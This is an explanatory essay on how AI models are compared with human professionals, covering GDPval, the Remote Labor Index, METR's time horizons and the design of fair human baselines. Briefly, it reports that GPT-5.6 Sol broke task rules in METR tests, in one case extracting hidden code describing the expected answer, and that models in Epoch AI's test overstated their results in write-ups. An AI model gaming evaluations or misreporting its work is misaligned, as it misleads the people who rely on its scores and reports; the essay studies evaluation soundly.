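Presentation, as well as content, affected the results. Claude did best on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 45% to 48% of comparisons on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides but only 14% on plain text. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so they may also have been harder. But when OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting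 faults, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients also care whether a chart runs off the page, but fixing the chart doesn't improve the model's analysis.

The requests also contained more information than many real ones. Graders considered 89% of them well specified. In another test, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Professionals might also have struggled with the shorter requests, but the paper doesn't report testing them. In their own jobs, however, they would often know the client, the firm's habits and what happened last time.

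### Scores in 2026

Scores rose quickly after the first paper. A December 2025 blog post by Aman Arora discusses a score of 70.9%, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%.

The April announcement doesn't say who did the grading. If people graded the work as they did in 2025, the models were clearly ahead of the human deliverables, and noise in the grading would make their lead look smaller than it was. If OpenAI used an automated grader, the scores are harder to trust, especially the gap of less than five points between its own model and Anthropic's. The public tasks had also been available for months, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar ones.

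OpenAI's later announcements give no score against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, instead lists results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives models Elo ratings, like those of chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494, which on the usual Elo scale means that Sol's work would beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its next major model, doesn't mention GDPval. In Artificial Analysis' more recent *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, and the next two models are within ten points of it.

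These ratings show that models have continued to improve since April. But the ratings compare models with one another, so they can't show how far ahead of professionals the models now are.

### GDPval and the standards for expert performance

GDPval meets Ericsson's standard of representative tasks unusually well. Its tasks come from real jobs and take hours, unlike the five-second memory tests in the chess laboratory. Professionals rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation. GDPval also uses the same study design for lawyers, nurses and engineers. Hiding the source of each deliverable reduces graders' prejudice for or against AI.

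The human side of the comparison is weaker because OpenAI chose its professionals by experience and reputation, without measuring their skill. Their former employers included selective organisations such as Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital, which suggests that most were competent, but not that they were better than their colleagues.

Each task also has only one human deliverable. Gizmodo reports that the task writers produced these deliverables themselves, which probably gave them an advantage because they knew what they wanted when they wrote the request. Reviewers checked that the requests were clear enough for a colleague, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The business experts in EuroExec had a similar advantage when they answered their own questions.

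Having a second professional do each task, and graders compare the two human versions, would be a natural check, but the paper reports no such comparison. Claude matched or beat the task writers 47.6% of the time in 2025. That would already have been better than the typical professional if second professionals had done so only 40% of the time, but worse if they had done so 60% of the time.

A win rate also can't establish where a model ranks among professionals. A model that scores 85% might always beat the weaker 85% of professionals and always lose to the other 15%. Or it might beat every professional in 85% of tasks, in which case nobody in the occupation is better. This difference matters for forecasts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, because the model would fall short of that threshold in the first case and far exceed it in the second. Telling the two cases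 apart requires several results from the same person, and GDPval's published scores aren't broken down by professional.

The results for single occupations are even less certain, because each rests on five public tasks and one unusual task can change the score by up to 20 points. The 220 public tasks cover only about 14% of the 1,470 tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for these occupations. OpenAI left out work that needs communication with other people, confidential personal data, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

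Blind grading was imperfect too. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Graders who guessed that a report came from AI might have rated it lower or higher as a result, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Graders also judged the work without seeing its consequences. In 109 minutes, a professional can spot a missing section or a wrong total, but may not notice a hidden mistake in a financial model that took a colleague two days to build. Graders can't wait to see whether a sales plan increases sales either, so they lack the feedback that good judgement depends on.

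### Self-reported times

OpenAI also used GDPval to estimate how much time models could save, based on the professionals' own reports of how long the tasks took them. Other professionals checked the reports, but nobody timed the work. One part of the paper gives an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the public tasks, and another gives 9.5 hours.

The difference matters because the estimated savings were small. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than people at producing a deliverable, so it took about four and a half minutes. But someone has to check the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough. OpenAI assumed that this would happen whenever GPT-5 failed to win, which was 61% of the time. The expected time per task is then

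4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 11% less than 404 minutes. If the professionals overstated their times by 50% and really took 269 minutes, using GPT-5 would have taken them longer, about 278 minutes. If the right average is 9.5 hours, the saving would be larger. The calculation also assumes that a professional would throw away every GPT-5 deliverable that lost, although graders considered almost half of those acceptable.

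### Whether higher scores lead to more use

If GDPval measures useful skill, people should use a model more for the kinds of work in which its score has risen. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tested this with data on business customers. It compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval tasks relevant to each department with how fast that department's use of OpenAI's most advanced models grew.

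According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation between gains on GDPval and growth in use across 19 departments was 0.34, so the gains accounted for about 12% of the differences in growth. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which is compatible with a strong relation or none. Use is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a department may adopt a model for its price or because a manager likes it.

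### The Remote Labor Index

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The 358 freelancers the researchers recruited had done an average of 89 earlier jobs there. They sold the researchers the original brief, the input files and their finished work, and reported how long the work had taken and what it had cost.

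The projects are larger than GDPval's tasks. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. They cover 23 kinds of work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. A project might involve making an animated advertisement or a playable web game.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out many steps on its own, gets the brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer's work has minor flaws, the AI's may have similar ones and still pass. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

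In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. These scores differ by only a few projects, so the ranking is weak evidence that one agent is better than another. The agents' failures were often obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and damaged or unusable files in 18%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

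Unlike in GDPval, the evaluators knew which version was the human's, because they used it as the reference. They also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison, and stopped early if they found a serious fault. Knowing the source could hardly have changed the verdict on an empty file, but it could affect close decisions, which are more common now that agents do better work.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. But agreement was easy because nearly every project in their study failed. If each evaluator had accepted a random 3% of the deliverables, any two of them would still have agreed about 94% of the time.

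There is better evidence that the low scores were right. The researchers rechecked every success, and two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so the best agent's true score could have been around 8%, which is still far below its competitors' scores on GDPval.

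In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported an automation rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 16 times the best result of 13 months earlier, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators' consistency matters much more at these levels. The original paper predicted that evaluators would agree less as AI work became more complex, so the 94.4% agreement from 2025 doesn't show how reliable the new scores are.

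### Why the results differed

The table compares the two studies. GDPval's times are for its public tasks.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Common products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, graphics, audio, games |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Human standard | Task writer's deliverable | Freelancer's past work |
| Graders told which was human | No | Yes |
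| Average grading time | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Highest score in 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November) |

The gap can't be due to different models, because both tests included GPT-5. There is also little sign that the freelancers set a higher standard. Their average project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, which is about $22 an hour, while typical wages in GDPval's occupations are about $54. Pay is only a rough guide to skill, though, especially when freelancers live in countries with different wages.

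Asking whether a client would accept the work doesn't explain the gap between the two tests either, because that standard would have made the gap even wider. Graders considered GPT-5's work acceptable in almost half of its GDPval losses. Adding these to its wins, along with the losses that other graders reversed, suggests that about 82% of its deliverables were usable.

The main reason was probably the kind of work. In 2025, models were good at text and code but poor at checking things that people have to see, hear or operate. An agent could write the code for a game without being able to play it properly, or produce several pictures of a house without noticing that the windows had moved. Many Remote Labor Index projects need this kind of checking. The index also excludes content writing, partly because models could already do much of it, and most legal work, for privacy reasons. GDPval,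 by contrast, includes lawyers and journalists.

Task length probably contributed as well. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Longer projects give an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole result. But longer tasks also tend to involve different work, so neither study can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

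Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They argue that good results on it show that AI can help people work, but not that it can complete whole projects. Their description is too narrow, because GDPval's tasks also include engineering designs and video, and some take weeks. The Remote Labor Index also covers only part of remote work. It leaves out projects that need a team or conversations with the client, and it includes only 23 of the 64 kinds of work on Upwork.

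Both figures from October 2025 were therefore reasonable measures of different kinds of work. A firm could expect useful work from the best models if it wanted a first draft of a market report, but not if it wanted an animated film. That difference remains, since Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis's ranking on GDPval tasks but still fails almost four out of five projects in the Remote Labor Index.

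## Timed and repeated trials on the same tasks

OpenAI relied on professionals' own reports of how long the GDPval tasks took and compared the models with only one human version of each task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays people to attempt the same tasks as the models and records how long the people take. It uses these times to measure difficulty, so it can describe a model by the length of the tasks the model can complete.

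Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes skilled people two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

### How METR times people

The original study used 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, people pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

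The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR therefore chose them by background, as OpenAI did, but it also learned which of them could do each task. They worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing and beating other participants' times, so they had more reason to do their best than professionals on a flat fee. For tasks that take only seconds, METR timed its own staff.

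METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times of everyone who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very slow people, and it predicted the models' success better. For 21 tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length.

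People made 558 attempts at tasks lasting a minute or more and succeeded in 286 (51%). Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts, partly because many seemed to have failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom. The pay scheme also gave participants a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task that would earn them more.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after five. METR records a length of two hours, although the second person would have needed more than five. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changes their growth rate by less than 10%.

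Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the participants. Their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half, even though METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours. The researchers think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. Still, when a model completes half the tasks of a given length, people would not necessarily complete nearly all of them.

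Completion times also vary a lot. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If the true length is two hours, four out of five successful attempts will take between 40 minutes and six hours. The geometric mean of four such attempts would usually fall between about 1.2 and 3.3 hours. Some of this variation reflects differences in skill, which METR averages out. A time horizon therefore compares a model with typical participants who succeeded, and can't show whether the model would beat the best tenth of them.

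### Fitting a model's time horizon

In the original study, each model attempted every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, when t equals h. The slope β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

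If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99%, but METR doesn't report a time horizon for that level. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

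A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this pattern for GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A professional might show a similar pattern on tasks from several specialisms, because expertise in one often doesn't extend to another.

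### Estimates in 2026

GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days, or just over four months, for models since 2023.

The table shows METR's estimates for three models from 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
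|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR (2026) gives two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often broke the rules. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. This may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without breaking the rules, but counting them as successes would give it credit for work it didn't do.

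The confidence intervals are wide because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. METR calls any estimate above that length unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that METR has had to guess the length of the longest tasks more often than it has measured it.

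METR also tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on METR's own choices. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine learning tasks. When METR instead changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The better record lowered the score because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises its predictions for very long tasks.

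The time people take is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may explain part of the unevenness, because it makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for a model.

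METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, including work that requires judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, but rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The fast growth in time horizons therefore applies mainly to tasks whose results a computer can check.

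### Contractors and maintainers

METR writes most of its tasks to require little background knowledge. It compares a model's time horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do, not someone who already knows the project. To see how much knowing the project matters, Kwa and colleagues took real problems from METR's own code and timed both outside contractors and the staff who maintain that code. A contractor's solution scored 1 if the maintainers could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had minor flaws, and 0.25 if it needed changes before they could accept it.

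| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Change a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 0.25 |
| Solve one part of a two-part problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

The contractors took about 12 times as long on average, again using the geometric mean. This average is very rough because it covers only four problems, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the problem. The ratio for the statistical procedure is probably too low, because the contractor's solution still needed changes.

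Familiarity probably explains most of the gap. Adding comments to ten files requires knowing what the code does, but not outstanding programming skill. The contractors also had to learn tools and statistical methods that the maintainers already knew. METR's staff may be better programmers as well, and we can't rule this out because the maintainers didn't work on code that the contractors knew. If each group were much faster in its own code, familiarity would clearly be the reason. Bilalić and colleagues found something similar in chess, where grandmasters played like ordinary masters outside their usual openings.

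How impressive a model looks depends on whose time it is compared with. Adding the comments correctly was a 93-minute task by the contractor's time but a five-minute task by the maintainer's. None of the three models METR tested, all from 2024, managed it in about 30 attempts, though anyone who knew only the maintainer's time would have expected them to succeed. Across all the problems, the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. But the models struggled for a different reason from the contractors, because their trouble was with the wider context of the code rather than the tools.

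Dividing every published time horizon by 12 would be wrong, because METR's usual tasks need little background knowledge and a maintainer would have less of an advantage on them. But a firm that wants to replace the engineer who has run its billing system for years should compare a model with that engineer. For a firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer, a newcomer's time is the better comparison.

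Familiarity also seems to make people better graders. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, while contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6.

### Developers working with AI in their own code

METR has also tested whether AI helps people who know their code well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Random assignment prevented developers from using AI only on easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it is.

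The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the study, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had reduced it by 20%.

This is a good reason to distrust professionals' reports of how much time AI saves them. It is weaker evidence against reports of how long a single task took, such as those in GDPval, because the developers had to compare the time a task took with AI to the time it took without, and they could only guess one of the two.

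The result is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new participants took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helps most on those tasks.

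### Twenty attempts at the same analysis

METR's time horizons depend only on whether an attempt succeeds, so a small mistake counts the same as a disastrous one. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured how large a model's errors were and how much its work varied when it repeated the same task. They used a 2016 statistics competition in which each team wrote one program to analyse 7,700 datasets that the team couldn't see. The datasets came from simulated studies of a treatment, so the organisers knew the true effect in each. Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians.

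Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times and got 20 programs. They measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which a treatment effect of 0.8 would be large. Each program's score was its root mean squared error, the square root of its average squared error across all the datasets.

Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Five ran but had errors of about 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations. Eight used an existing software package for a method called causal forests, and their errors were similar to those of middle-ranking human entries. In the other four and the five that failed badly, the model tried to write a different method from scratch and made mistakes such as weighting the data incorrectly. No program was as accurate as the best human entries.

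The errors in the billions are less informative than they look, because squaring gives huge weight to the worst cases. A program that was perfect on 7,699 datasets and wrong by 88 standard deviations on the last would have a root mean squared error of 1. A user would also immediately notice an estimated effect of a billion standard deviations. The eight better programs produced 95% uncertainty intervals that were wider than those of most human entries but contained the true effect less often. A user who didn't know the true effects would have no simple way to notice this problem.

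Perrett and colleagues also compare the consistency of people and the model. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.029 for the human entries and about 58 billion for the model's. But the human figure measures variation between teams that each entered their best program, while the model's measures variation between repeated attempts by one model, so the study doesn't show how consistent a single statistician would be. The teams had presumably tested their programs before entering them, whereas three of the model's programs couldn't run, which suggests it hadn't tested them. Codex 5.2 is also several generations old, so its success rate is a poor guide to current models.

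Consistency matters because expert performance has to be reproducible. A client usually pays for one analysis and may not be able to tell whether it is good. Codex produced a competitive program in only eight of 20 attempts. Few colleagues would call a statistician with the same record an expert in this kind of analysis. But consistency alone isn't enough, since someone can be consistently wrong and still score high on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index.

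A model can repeat a task far more cheaply than a person can. If each attempt has a 40% chance of producing a good program, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one. But someone still has to recognise which programs are good, and that may require a statistician.

### One excellent human result as the bar

Perrett and colleagues had nine expert entries, so they could see roughly where the model's programs ranked among them. The research group Epoch AI instead used a single human result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

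The 15% measures how much the model's method improved training, so it doesn't put GPT-5.6 Sol at the 15th percentile of researchers. Researchers usually publish a method because it works, and others may have tried the same problem without success. If 20 ordinary machine learning researchers were given the same budget, 15% would be a good result if most of them achieved nothing, but a poor one if most achieved half of the gain.

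A standard this high is useful for testing whether AI can replace the best researchers, as the AI Futures Project expects it to. The two models' results are good evidence that they couldn't do so on this problem. If a model had matched the human method, that would have been weaker evidence that it could, because a single success can be luck.

Research is also hard to test in this way when nobody can measure the gain. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Epoch AI's test has a clear score, but Epoch AI can't use it for long, because new models learn about published methods during training. Two newer models already knew of the human method when Epoch AI tested them. They did better than the first two but still didn't fully solve the task, and we can't tell from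 their scores how much they would have discovered by themselves.

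## Designing a fair comparison between a model and professionals

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on recommending repairs to industrial equipment, compared nine people and 29 models on the same 40 questions. The people averaged 45%, and the best of them scored 67.5%. Twenty-one models beat the average person and seven beat the best one, though with so few questions none of those seven leads was statistically clear. These results would support both a company's claim that its model, one of the seven, outperforms people and a sceptic's reply that no model clearly beats the best person. A developer therefore needs to choose which level of human performance the model has to beat before running the test, and have a reason for the choice.

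Suppose a developer wants to know how its model compares with flood assessors, an occupation invented for this example. Insurers employ flood assessors to read a file with photographs of a damaged house, the owner's policy and several builders' quotes, estimate what the repairs should cost, and write a report on how much to pay. Each file takes about two hours.

### Choosing the files and the people

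The developer should draw most of the files at random from recent flood claims. If it asks assessors for interesting cases, it will get unusual ones. Ordinary claims may be too easy to show the difference between good and average assessors, so the developer also needs some disputed claims, scored separately. Twenty ordinary files and ten disputed ones would be enough. All of them should be unpublished and more recent than the model's training data. The developer also has to say what the comparison left out, such as visiting the house and talking to the owner.

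The insurer has audited these claims and knows what the repairs should have cost, so the developer can score the estimates against those costs and needs graders only for the written reports.

Next, the developer draws 60 assessors at random from the profession's register and gives each of them ten short files as a screening test. Ten is a reasonable number if an assessor's results vary from file to file about as much as assessors differ in skill. In that case, a score on one file has a reliability of 0.5, and an average over ten files has a reliability of 0.91. If the developer selected the top tenth of scorers on a single file, fewer than half of them would be in the top tenth by skill, compared with about four in five if it used ten files.

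Asking people whether they are experts is much cheaper, but it can fail to identify those who perform better. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared models with people at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The online workers may have misunderstood what kind of expertise the researchers meant, which is a risk whenever people classify themselves.

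The developer invites the six best of the 60 assessors and six from the middle. It adds six first-year trainees and six novices, who get a short written guide. The novices' results show whether the test measures expertise. If they do as well as the assessors, either the files are too easy or the occupation has no measurable expertise in this kind of work, and calling the model "expert-level" would be meaningless. The main test must use new files, because the top scorers in a screening test are partly lucky.

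### Tools, time, pay and repetition

The conditions of a test can change the result as much as the choice of people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people answer questions about images from ten benchmarks for vision-language models. Each participant saw some images for only 80 milliseconds before the question appeared. For other images, they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Their accuracy was 67% after the glimpse and 81% with unlimited time, and on one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people did after a glimpse, but only six scored higher than people did with unlimited time.

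Even with unlimited time, people were at a disadvantage on some images because they couldn't zoom in. They scored 61% on a benchmark of small details in large pictures, compared with about 99% for people in the benchmark's original results. The formats differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an assessor looking for a water stain in a photograph would clearly need to enlarge it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. This suits its purpose of comparing basic abilities such as memory and reasoning, but in a test of job performance, identical tools can be unfair to people. Flood assessors normally use a database of building prices and phone a builder when they are unsure, and they would lose the phone if the test allowed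 only tools that a model also uses. The files, instructions and scoring should be the same for both, but each should have the tools it would have at work.

People should also have as much time as they would at work, and the developer should record how long they take. A bonus for accurate estimates gives them a reason to try hard. Typesetters who were offered a bonus raised their output by more than half. The terms of the bonus matter, because METR's participants could earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another.

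Each file goes to two people from each of the four groups, which produces 240 reports, and the model attempts each file five times. The repeated attempts show how often the model makes a serious mistake. With two people from each group, graders can also compare human reports with one another, so the developer can measure how often one ordinary assessor's report beats another's and how often the best assessors' reports beat ordinary ones.

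### How grading errors change a win rate

Graders sometimes prefer the worse report, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. Their agreement with one another gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that there are no ties, that each grader picks the better report with probability q, and that graders make mistakes independently. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement, so

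q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a q of about 0.82. The win rate that the developer sees is then

observed win rate = 0.82 × true win rate + 0.18 × (1 − true win rate)

A model that produces the better report 90% of the time will appear to win about 76% of the time, and one that does so 20% of the time will appear to win about 31%. The majority verdict of three graders would be right about 92% of the time, so a true win rate of 90% would appear as 83% rather than 76%.

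These assumptions are too simple for real grading. Under them, even a perfect model would score only 82%, yet OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The reported score may be higher because OpenAI counted ties as successes and because graders presumably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is much better. But graders can also make the same mistakes. If neat formatting impresses all of them, they will often agree without being right, and q will be lower than an estimate based on their agreement.

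The developer can do better if it knows the right verdict for some of the comparisons. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a correction from 1978 that allows for different error rates in each direction. With q₁ as the chance that graders recognise a true win and q₀ as the chance that they recognise a true loss,

true win rate = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

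*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this formula to correct for errors by an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. Chen and colleagues prefer a simpler method that gives more precise estimates. If graders favour the model five percentage points too often on pairs where the right verdict is known, the developer subtracts five points from the model's overall win rate. For flood reports, the developer could use pairs in which one estimate is far closer to the audited cost, but these pairs test only whether graders notice bad estimates, not whether they recognise clear writing.

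### What a win against a top professional shows

A few wins against an excellent assessor are weak evidence that a model is excellent. Suppose the model is as good as the average assessor and faces one at the 90th percentile. If skill is normally distributed, that assessor is 1.28 standard deviations better. Suppose also that the quality of each one's reports varies independently from file to file, with the same standard deviation as skill has across assessors. The difference in quality between their reports on a file then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, in the same units. The model produces the better report when luck makes up for the gap of 1.28, which happens about 18% of the time.

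That figure depends heavily on how widely work varies from file to file. If the standard deviation were half as large, the model would win about 3% of the time, and if it were twice as large, about 33%. The flood test can measure this variation because each person does ten files.

The same assumptions imply that a model at the 90th percentile would beat a randomly chosen assessor about 77% of the time. With graders who are right 82% of the time, the developer would see the model win about 68% of comparisons. Requiring a 90% win rate as evidence of 90th-percentile performance would therefore set the threshold much too high.

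If the developer can't afford to screen 60 assessors, it could recruit five at random and use the best one as the bar. On average, five random people divide the profession's skill ranking into six equal parts, so the best of them averages the 83rd percentile (5/6). The best of nine would average the 90th. But groups vary, and the best of five is in the profession's top tenth only 41% of the time and below the 70th percentile 17% of the time.

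This calculation assumes that the five are a random sample of the profession and that the developer knows which of them is best. People who answer an advertisement or pass a CV check may not be a random sample. The developer also has to choose one person and use that person's reports for every file. If it instead takes the best of the five reports on each file, it creates a composite assessor who benefits from luck every time. With the same variation as before, that composite would be as good on average as a real assessor at the 95th percentile.

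### Reporting the human baseline

Many benchmark papers leave out the details needed to judge a comparison. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for vision-language models, and only 49 included a human baseline. Of those 49, 28 didn't say how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the tests may have been careful, but readers can't tell.

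The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses this problem for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The table applies the standard's items on human baselines to the flood test.

| STREAM asks for | The flood developer's answer |
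|---|---|
| Number of people, qualifications and recruitment | 12 assessors chosen from 60 by a screening test, 6 trainees and 6 novices |
| Scores with a measure of uncertainty, and differences between the human and AI tests | Results for each group; each person did 10 files, while the model did all 30 five times |
| Time allowed and resources available | Up to three hours per file, with a price database and a phone but no AI |
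| Motivation and time actually spent | Hourly pay and a bonus for accuracy; about two hours per file |
| If there is no human baseline, the reason and another way to interpret the scores | Not needed |

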